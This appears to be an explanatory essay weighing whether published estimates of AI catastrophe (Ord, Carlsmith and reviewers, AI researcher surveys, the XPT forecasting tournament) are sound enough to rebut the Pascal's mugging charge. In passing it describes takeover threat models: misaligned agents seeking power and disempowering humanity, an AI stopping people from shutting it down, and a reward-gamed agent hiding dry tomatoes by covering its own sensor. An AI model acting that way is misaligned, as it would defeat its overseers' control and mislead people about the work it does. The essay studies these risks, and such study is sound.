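# Are estimates of AI catastrophe reliable enough to answer the charge of Pascal's mugging?

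## What is Pascal's mugging, and how small a probability does it need?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. A stranger makes an enormous promise or threat that the listener thinks is almost certainly false, yet a standard rule for choosing under uncertainty still seems to require the listener to pay. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that a person should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The mugger's offer is finite, so objections to reasoning about infinite rewards don't apply to it.

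Critics use the phrase to accuse people who worry about AI catastrophe of multiplying a tiny, unsupported probability by enormous stakes, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have drawn a comparison with Pascal's wager. The usual reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years at 1 in 10. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

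Some of the disagreement comes from loose usage. People call any argument with low probabilities and huge stakes a mugging, which *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) dismisses as a "bastardized version". The original problem is more specific.

### How the payoff outruns the probability

The victim gets into trouble by maximising expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. A ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of $500 has an expected value of $5, so a person who follows this rule will pay anything less than $5 for it. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen (2022) writes expected value as EU(X) = Σ p(o)·u(o), where p(o) is the probability of outcome o under option X and u(o) measures how good that outcome is. The probabilities can be subjective,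 meaning that they express how strongly a person believes something and need not come from data or a model. The mugger relies on this, because there are no statistics on how often strangers have magical powers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). His mugger demands five dollars, and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows give 3↑↑3, which is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of exponents with that many threes, and the mugger's number, with four arrows, is far larger.

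The problem arises because such a number is unimaginably large but very short to write down. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the preference for simple explanations, assigns each hypothesis a probability that halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program describing it. Suppose each extra arrow adds ten bits to the program, which reduces the probability by a factor of 1,024. Going from one arrow to two multiplies the number of victims by about 282 billion, so the expected loss still rises some 276 million times. Going from two arrows to three increases it far more. Yudkowsky was concerned with machines, because a person would dismiss the mugger, but an AI built to carry out this calculation would have no instinct to stop it. He admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

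*Pascal's mugging*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), presents the problem without the technical apparatus. In its dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal into handing over his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the man would come back with ten times the money at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money, but Pascal reasonably declines because he thinks a repayment of 20,000 livres is much less likely than one of 100. The mugger stops offering money and claims to have magical powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal answers 1 in 10 quadrillion (1 in 10^16).

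The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal. At the probability Pascal assigns, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would exactly break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is an expected 100 days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is probably to assign the same probability to every promise, however large. A stranger who gains by exaggerating becomes less credible as he promises more, and if his credibility falls as fast as the promise grows, the expected payoff doesn't increase. Pascal also assumes that value has no upper limit, so that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, but someone for whom extra days add less and less value, up to a limit, can refuse the deal.

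AI catastrophe may not have the same structure. The number of living people it could kill is about 8 billion, and no advocate can raise that number to win an argument. But advocates can add future generations, and Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) builds a mugging from them. A stranger in a pub hands Pascal's descendant some literature on existential risk. Earth may stay habitable for a billion years with a billion people alive at any time, which leaves room for about ten quadrillion lives. The stranger then tells him that a secret organisation is preparing a plague, and that the brewery's vaccine laboratory needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so buying the stranger a pint would save humanity. The descendant gives the plague one chance in a billion and the brewery story one in a million, for a combined probability of one in a quadrillion. With ten quadrillion lives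 at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

The descendant protests that humanity has a 99% chance of going extinct later anyway. That cuts the figure to a tenth of a life, which is still a bargain for £2. Worse, every choice of shop or driving route must slightly alter the odds of extinction, so he will face the same calculation every waking moment. Anyone defending concern about AI has to distinguish it from this case in particular, because Balfour's mugger takes his stakes from published research and doesn't rely on magic.

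### Where "Pascalian" begins

An obvious defence is to ignore very small probabilities. A probability is called Pascalian if it is so small that many people think it should not drive a decision, whatever the stakes. People have argued since the eighteenth century about how small that is.

The French naturalist Buffon set the threshold for ignoring a probability at 1 in 10,000. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) translates his 1777 argument, which starts from mortality tables. The odds were 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would live through the next day. Men of that age do not fear dying within 24 hours, so Buffon concluded that any chance as small as theirs "must be regarded as zero". The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli wrote back that the tables include men who are already ill, and that the principle seemed to lead to 1 in 100,000.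 Buffon partly agreed but did not change his threshold.

Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* (1796), agreed that people ignore such chances but denied that they are right to do so, writing that "our courage is the effect of thoughtlessness". He imagined a public lottery that drew one of 10,000 names for immediate death, and doubted that anyone whose name was included would feel completely at ease.

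The philosopher Bradley Monton defends cut-offs in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Kosonen reports that Monton sets his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats fifty tails in a row from a fair coin as having no chance of happening. That is more than eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below Buffon's cut-off. Monton thinks people can choose their own cut-offs, within reason. Someone who adopted his could refuse Bostrom's mugger, where the probability is 1 in 10 quadrillion, but would still have to buy the pint in Balfour's example.

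Another approach is to look at the risks people already guard against. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) observes that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. Airlines also train pilots to handle engine failures, which happen about once in 400,000 flight hours.

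*Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives two reasons to doubt the seat-belt comparison. Wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, so it is no evidence that people would make large sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance. And the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, which is arguably the risk a habitual belt-wearer has in mind. Both points seem right as limits on what the comparison can prove. A one-in-a-million chance can still matter when the precaution is easy, but how much a person should give up for it remains open.

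But lifetime risk also poses a problem for cut-offs, because the same danger is above Buffon's threshold when a driver counts it over a lifetime and below it when the driver counts it per mile. Kosonen applies this to extinction, where the chance of an asteroid ending humanity in one particular hour of January 2055 may be negligible even if the chance over a century is not. A defender of cut-offs therefore needs a rule for deciding which outcomes to group together. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any such rule either brings back verdicts as extreme as Pascal's or leads to circular preferences, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

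For probabilities of the size that people usually quote for AI, this dispute hardly matters. Take the 8 billion people now alive and suppose that a catastrophe would kill all of them. (An existential catastrophe might not, so these are figures for extinction.)

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths among people now alive | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | Ord's estimate for AI |
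| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | Buffon's cut-off |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | Driving 500 miles |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | 0.000004 | Monton's cut-off |
| 1 in 10^20 | 0.00000000008 | |

Even a probability of about one in a million is a substantial worry for someone who cares only about people alive today. At 1 in 10^20, the expected toll among them is less than a billionth of a death, so the risk matters only if we also count an astronomical number of future lives. With 10^24 future lives, the main estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use, the same probability gives an expected loss of 10,000 lives. The argument then depends entirely on the size of the stakes, as it does in Pascal's mugging.

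### The chance of averting it

An expected toll of 800 million measures the danger, but it doesn't show that anyone can reduce that danger. The usual reply to the mugging charge tends not to address whether anyone can.

An argument posted online in April 2026 uses a story to distinguish the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that someone can avert it. God will toss a coin at the end of time, and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for a wallet. The probability of hell is 50%, but the offer is plainly a mugging because the stranger almost certainly has no influence over the coin. Similarly, a person deciding whether to work on AI safety needs to consider how likely the work is to avert a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, not just how likely a catastrophe is.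 The post also defends AI safety work, on the grounds that the outcome is still open and that only a few acquaintances separate most people from the presidents and chief executives who will influence it.

This damages the usual reply less for a government than for an individual. A government that accepts a 1 in 10 risk can fairly assume that a large effort would reduce it, but an individual cannot assume nearly as much about their own contribution. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 80,000 expected lives saved, at $12,500 each. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* assumes that bednets save a life for about $4,000, so on this lower bound AI safety would be the worse buy for a donor who counts only people now alive. But that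 would be an ordinary difference in cost-effectiveness, of the kind charities compare all the time, and not a case of Pascal's mugging.

If the effect of spending is proportional to the amount, a donor who gives $10,000 of the billion has a one in ten billion chance of averting the catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill arrive at the same figure for a single donor, and concede that few everyday decisions depend on probabilities that small. It is a million times smaller than Buffon's cut-off and about 200,000 times larger than Monton's.

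Voters act on comparable odds. In an election with n voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly between 1/n and 10/n, depending on how close the race is. With 100 million voters, that is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. But a better government benefits the whole population, so as the number of voters grows, the total benefit rises about as fast as the chance falls. Few people consider conscientious voting a case of Pascal's mugging.

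In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and a large number of defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. The asteroid will probably miss Earth if all of them fire, but if each crew ignores its own tiny chance, nobody fires and everyone dies. Someone who ignores probabilities below a cut-off must either accept that result or let people judge their efforts jointly, which would also allow work on existential risk to count. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that each unit of effort on any large project that either succeeds or fails adds only a tiny probability of success. He thinks such a project is a Pascalian gamble only if the project as a whole has a tiny chance of succeeding.

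These replies seem adequate for a contribution to an effort that already has many contributors and some prospect of success. They are weaker for a person working alone on something unlikely to succeed. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts joint judgement but would still ignore a researcher whose work lowered the risk by 1 in 10^20. Also, a driver's decision about the seat belt today shapes a lifetime of later decisions, whereas a donor has little influence over what other donors do.

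Voting also differs from AI safety in that past elections and polls give people a fair idea of the odds that one vote will be decisive. Astronomers can likewise put the risk of a planet-killing asteroid at roughly one in a million to one in ten million per century, because they have a record of impacts and can look for the asteroids. Pascal made up his 1 in 10 quadrillion on the spot. He might as easily have said 1 in 10^30, and the mugger's calculation would then have failed. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to determine the probability of a very improbable outcome, and that rounding that probability down to zero can then be reasonable.

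Critics who call concern about AI a Pascal's mugging may therefore be making either of two objections. The first is that the probability is tiny, either of the catastrophe or of averting it. An estimate of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, if roughly right, answers this objection only for the probability of catastrophe. The second is that the probability is unsupported. A high estimate doesn't answer that, because a person can invent 10% as easily as one in a quadrillion. The answer has to rest on how Ord, the surveyed researchers and the forecasters arrived at their figures.

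## What do Ord's estimate and the expert surveys rest on?

Ord published his estimate of 1 in 10 in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. The estimate is for unaligned AI, roughly AI whose goals conflict with human values, and it is his highest for any single risk. He gives engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each.

### How Ord reached 1 in 10

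Ord starts from what he takes to be the overall view of AI experts, that there is about a 1 in 2 chance of AI agents outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. He then judges how likely such agents would be to take control of humanity's future. His final estimate of 1 in 10 implies that he puts this likelihood at about 1 in 5.

The even odds have some outside support from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Ord cites and the research group AI Impacts has since repeated. On average, its respondents saw a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Ord mentions in a footnote that when the survey asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was more than seventy years later. Because Ord draws on this survey, people who answer the mugging charge by citing both him and the surveys are counting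 some of the same evidence twice.

The 1 in 5 is Ord's subjective probability, and he concedes that the arguments behind it are "far from watertight". He also says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA finds that margin surprisingly narrow because even the order of magnitude seems uncertain. MichaelA also can't tell whether "unaligned AI" includes an AI that faithfully serves a malicious operator. If Ord left such cases out, his total estimate of the risk from AI would be higher than 1 in 10.

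Ord thinks the exact figure matters less than it seems to. He argues that a sceptic who says 1 in 100 is close to his own view of 1 in 10, because it wouldn't take much evidence to move a person from one to the other, and that a 1 in 100 risk would still be a key global priority. The evidence would have to be eleven times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, which would change the odds from 1:99 to 1:9. Ord seems right that a 1 in 100 risk would still be a priority. But equally strong evidence against a catastrophe would lower his own estimate to 1 in 100, and a second piece would lower it to about 1 in 1,000.

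A critic objects in an online essay that Ord never explains how he derived his numbers, so nobody can check them. Ord's defence is that he knows more about the risks than he could fit into a few pages. Like Ord, the critic starts from even odds of sufficiently capable AI, but then multiplies by 10% for each of three further conditions: that the AI gains the power to usurp humanity, that it has a reason to, and that it keeps control permanently. This gives 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. The two estimates differ only in the risk once such AI exists, which Ord's figure implies is 1 in 5 and the critic puts at 1 in 1,000.

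The critic's reasons are substantial. Dictators have risen more through loyalty and political skill than through intellect, and an AI need not be the single-minded maximiser that Ord's argument seems to assume. The critic's numbers are much weaker, because the critic calls each step "unlikely" and counts that as 10%. Counting it as 20% would raise the estimate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 250. The critic asks readers not to take the figures very seriously, and even 1 in 2,000 is above Buffon's cut-off.

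Ord has not revised his estimate. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he explained that he had rounded his original numbers, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. He called the changes in AI risk "mixed". He said the leading systems had changed from game-playing agents, which knew nothing of human values, to language models trained on a vast amount of human writing. The difficulty was now "making them care" about ethics rather than teaching them about it. Governments had begun to take the risk seriously, but the largest technology companies had begun to race each other.

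### Splitting the risk into steps

An estimate is easier to criticise if its author shows the steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a report he made public in April 2021. He broke the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

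Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked outsiders to review the report. Carlsmith (2021) collected their probabilities in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, 0.00002%, or about 1 in 5 million.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable | 65% | 75% | 0.9 |
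| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1% | 400 |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 65% | 30% | 2.2 |
| They end up disempowering all of humanity | 40% | 0.5% | 80 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 1.0 |
| All six | 5% | 0.00002% | about 250,000 |

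Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree mostly about two of the six steps: how difficult alignment is, and whether power-seeking would disempower everyone. With Carlsmith's values for those two steps and Thorstad's for the other four, the total is about 0.7%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 250,000, but a gap that large can also arise without a large disagreement at any single step, because differing by a factor of about eight at all six steps produces a gap of about 262,000.

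In his review, Thorstad asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because it is useful for almost anything. He also doubted that humanity's disempowerment would be permanent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) develops the first point. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Likewise, an AI might find power useful without wanting it enough to disempower humanity permanently, but the argument for catastrophe requires that it want power that much.

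People who think AI would go that far point to training that has gone wrong. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad answers that many such examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models show a good grasp of morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it said no and explained why. But this is weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do, since a system can identify an act as wrong and still do it. Ord likewise distinguished knowing about ethics from caring about it.

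Thorstad also concludes only that the leading arguments don't establish catastrophic power-seeking. That is a weaker claim than his estimate, because an unproven claim can still be fairly likely. He could reply that such a strong claim deserves a low probability until someone supports it. But choosing 0.1% rather than 5% for a step would still be a personal judgement, much like Ord's 1 in 5.

Other reviewers thought Carlsmith's estimate far too low. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave more than 77%. Eli Lifland objects in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that breaking the risk into steps may push estimates down. Carlsmith's list makes catastrophe depend on six things all happening. One could instead list the things humanity has to get right to avoid catastrophe. If there were five, each with an 80% chance, humanity would avoid catastrophe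 only about a third of the time.

The median of the twelve reviewers' estimates is a little under 3%, and ten of the twelve gave at least 0.4%. Thorstad is therefore an outlier, but the median estimate of twelve people chosen by one foundation is weak evidence of what informed people in general believe.

### The survey of AI researchers

ESPAI covers far more people. In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before, and offered most of them $50 to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 responded, a rate of 15%. Nearly all of them answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

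| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. In a separate question, respondents assumed that machines will one day outperform humans at every task and judged how good or bad the long-run result would be. The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, was again 5%, and the mean was 9%.

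Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because losing control is only one of the ways those advances could cause extinction. Yet the median estimate for losing control was twice as high. Each person saw only one of the three versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the groups were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference in means. Perhaps mentioning a specific danger made it easier to imagine.

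Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of when AI would arrive. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047, but they did not give the full automation of all occupations a 50% chance until 2116. Grace and colleagues say such effects suggest that even the aggregate answers may be inaccurate, and note that in another study a change of format lowered estimates of AI extinction risk by nearly six orders of magnitude. They describe their respondents as experts in AI but not in forecasting. The average of many poor guesses can still be good, although critics dispute that averaging helps when nobody has relevant knowledge.

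The 5% covers disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts doesn't know how respondents would divide it between the two, but suspects that the share for extinction is low. Multiplying 5% by 8 billion people would therefore overstate the expected deaths.

### Did worried researchers answer more often?

The survey's response rate was 15%, so the result could be misleading if worried researchers were more likely to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others pointed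 out that AI Impacts receives money from funders in the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so roughly 10% at most work on AI safety. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate was still 5%.

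Grace also considers people who refused to respond because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might be about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts that there are so many. Even if the share were 10% and all of these people would have answered zero, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, provided that the other non-respondents resemble the people who did respond. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile is also 5%, so the bias would have to be much larger to bring the median down. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper from October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that most groups responded at similar rates.

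This is a good defence of the sample, but it raises doubts about what the answers mean. The survey illustrated the option "very little" with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and people who chose it can hardly have studied how AI might cause a catastrophe. If they give the same median as everyone else, the 5% may be little more than a common way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers, so reflection doesn't seem to lower the estimates. Still, the survey is much better evidence of what AI researchers believe than of how large the risk is.

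It is also getting old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the results still appear to be unpublished, so the latest published answers date from October 2023. In March 2026 the creator of the Manifold prediction market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) extended its deadline to wait for the 2024 results.

### Higher numbers from people who work on the risk

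More recent figures are higher, but they come from narrower groups. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed the leaders and thinkers they had invited. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and nobody gave less than 5%. The question did not mention AI, so the estimates cover all causes.

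The organisers warn that such a group probably leans towards people who already think these risks deserve their careers. This is a selection effect, because who enters the sample depends on the belief being measured. The effect could be strong. About one in ten ESPAI respondents gave at least a 25% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and a summit of only those people would produce a median of 25% or more without anyone having changed their mind.

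*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who had chosen to attend an event on AI risk at Harvard University, using a question adapted from ESPAI. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in ESPAI. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, though the audience also answered a slightly different question, more than two years later, and gave ranges instead of exact numbers.

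The same caution applies to the estimate of Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic. According to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he personally puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. This is far more pessimistic than Ord's 1 in 10, which covers a century (about 1% per decade if the risk is constant) and includes catastrophes that leave people alive. Hubinger knows the technology much better than most survey respondents. But people who think the risk is negligible rarely choose a career in preventing it, so a high estimate from someone in his position is not surprising.

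Selection doesn't show that these people are wrong. Some of them may have entered the field because they studied the arguments and found them convincing. We can't tell from their estimates alone whether that happened or whether the field attracts people who were already worried.

### The statement on extinction risk

Advocates also cite a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom Ord describes as two of the founders of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

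The statement is good evidence that some people who understand AI are worried about extinction. But it gives no probability, and its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't imply one, since Ord considers both of those risks serious even though his estimates for them differ by a factor of more than thirty. Someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 50% or at 1 in 1,000 could sign. So could someone who put it at 1 in a billion but considered extinction bad enough to outweigh the odds, which is the reasoning that critics call a Pascal's mugging.

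## What did the forecasting tournament find, and whose record is better?

AI researchers who answer surveys or sign statements seldom have a forecasting record that anyone can check. Superforecasters have one, because they earned the name by giving unusually accurate answers in earlier tournaments to questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The institute asked superforecasters and experts how likely humanity is to go extinct, and rewarded them for arguing about it well.

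### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. Everyone first made forecasts alone. The institute then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, where they discussed the questions and could revise their answers. Next it combined the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts. Ezra Karger, an economist who led the project, said the participants wrote more than five million words of explanation (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

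For short-run questions, the institute set money aside to pay bonuses for accuracy in 2024 and 2030. Nobody can wait until 2100 to reward an accurate forecast, so for longer-run questions it asked participants to predict what superforecasters and experts would answer and rewarded those who came closest, a method it calls reciprocal scoring. Some evidence suggests that the method works on short-run questions. In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people asked to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and more accurate than people with no incentive. XPT participants also voted for the teammates whose comments had helped most, and the winners received cash. But the headline figures are participants' own long-run forecasts, which were not rewarded for accuracy.

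The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
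| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that, across all causes, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is not a Pascalian probability by most standards. It is about 1 in 260, or 38 times Buffon's cut-off, and with 8 billion people alive it comes to some 30 million expected deaths. Ord's 1 in 10 is 26 times as high, but it also includes catastrophes that leave people alive and covers about twenty more years. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was much lower, at one in a million, the same as the risk of death from driving 500 miles.

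Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Karger takes this as a sign that experts don't simply overestimate every small probability. The agreement also fits a simpler pattern, in which people agree when they have a long record of past events to work from and disagree otherwise.

The groups also differed little about how capable AI would become. The experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. They differed far more about the effects. AI experts saw a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters saw a 2% to 3% chance. In the team discussions, people with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI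 could use engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons, would have a reason to stop people from shutting it down, and might need to succeed only once. The argument about remote populations is a much better reason to doubt extinction than to doubt catastrophe, and the superforecasters did think catastrophe more than five times as likely as extinction.

### The range behind the medians

Superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, but they disagreed widely. The highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and some people answered zero. Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million, an outlier among Carlsmith's reviewers, would not have put him among the most sceptical tenth of superforecasters.

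The AI experts' estimates of the risk by 2030 ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The experts worked in the same field and were answering the same question with the same definitions. Their estimates for 2100 were closer together, with most between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

It is also unclear whom the experts represent. The institute advertised through its professional networks and chose from about 500 applicants, which Karger calls a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, so the worry about selection in other surveys applies here too. But selection could also have lowered the experts' median, because people who consider the danger urgent may have had no time for a four-month tournament.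 It may also have raised the superforecasters' median, since three superforecasters told Karger they were staying away because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

### Why so few people changed their minds

In their first, private forecasts, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points had halved, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doesn't put much weight on even this change, because the news may have caused it and because participants who talk to each other are not independent data points. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

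Some of the debates went badly. Karger recalls that one expert cited Ord's book to justify a forecast, a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion got no further. The superforecaster had a point, given how much of Ord's figure rests on his own judgement.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the result would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially and updating their probabilities as they went. It would be less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely as the "risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded". Forecasters will find out if they are wrong about next year, but not if they are wrong about 2100. As evidence, Karger and colleagues report that people who were strongly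 worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

This evidence about the worried participants doesn't show that they were wrong. Someone who believes that AI will become dangerous in the 2040s should give extreme long-run forecasts and ordinary short-run ones. The sceptics changed their forecasts just as little, and a wish to confirm existing beliefs could explain their reluctance equally well. Some participants have offered more mundane reasons. They found it hard to argue about complicated subjects in comment threads with a dozen anonymous usernames, and one remembered feedback arriving so late that they had forgotten the original reasoning.

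Participants who best predicted others' answers tended to give lower estimates. The median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. This would favour the low figures if people who predict opinions well also predict the distant future well. Nobody knows whether they do, and the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

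### One in fifty or one in thirty million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. Their median estimates fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

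The first figure for AI, 2%, is 600,000 times the second, 1 in 30 million. With 8 billion people alive, the first means 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270. The second is also 3,000 times smaller than Buffon's cut-off, so whether an answer counts as Pascalian can depend on how the question is worded.

titotal explains the drop by anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain estimate to drift towards whatever number a person has just seen. In a well-known experiment, people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations after a wheel had landed on a high number. Odds of "1 in X" bring lotteries and lightning to mind, and could have pulled the graduates' answers down. But percentages could equally have pulled them up, because in everyday life people rarely use a percentage below 1%. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by several orders of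 magnitude, and the experiment doesn't show which.

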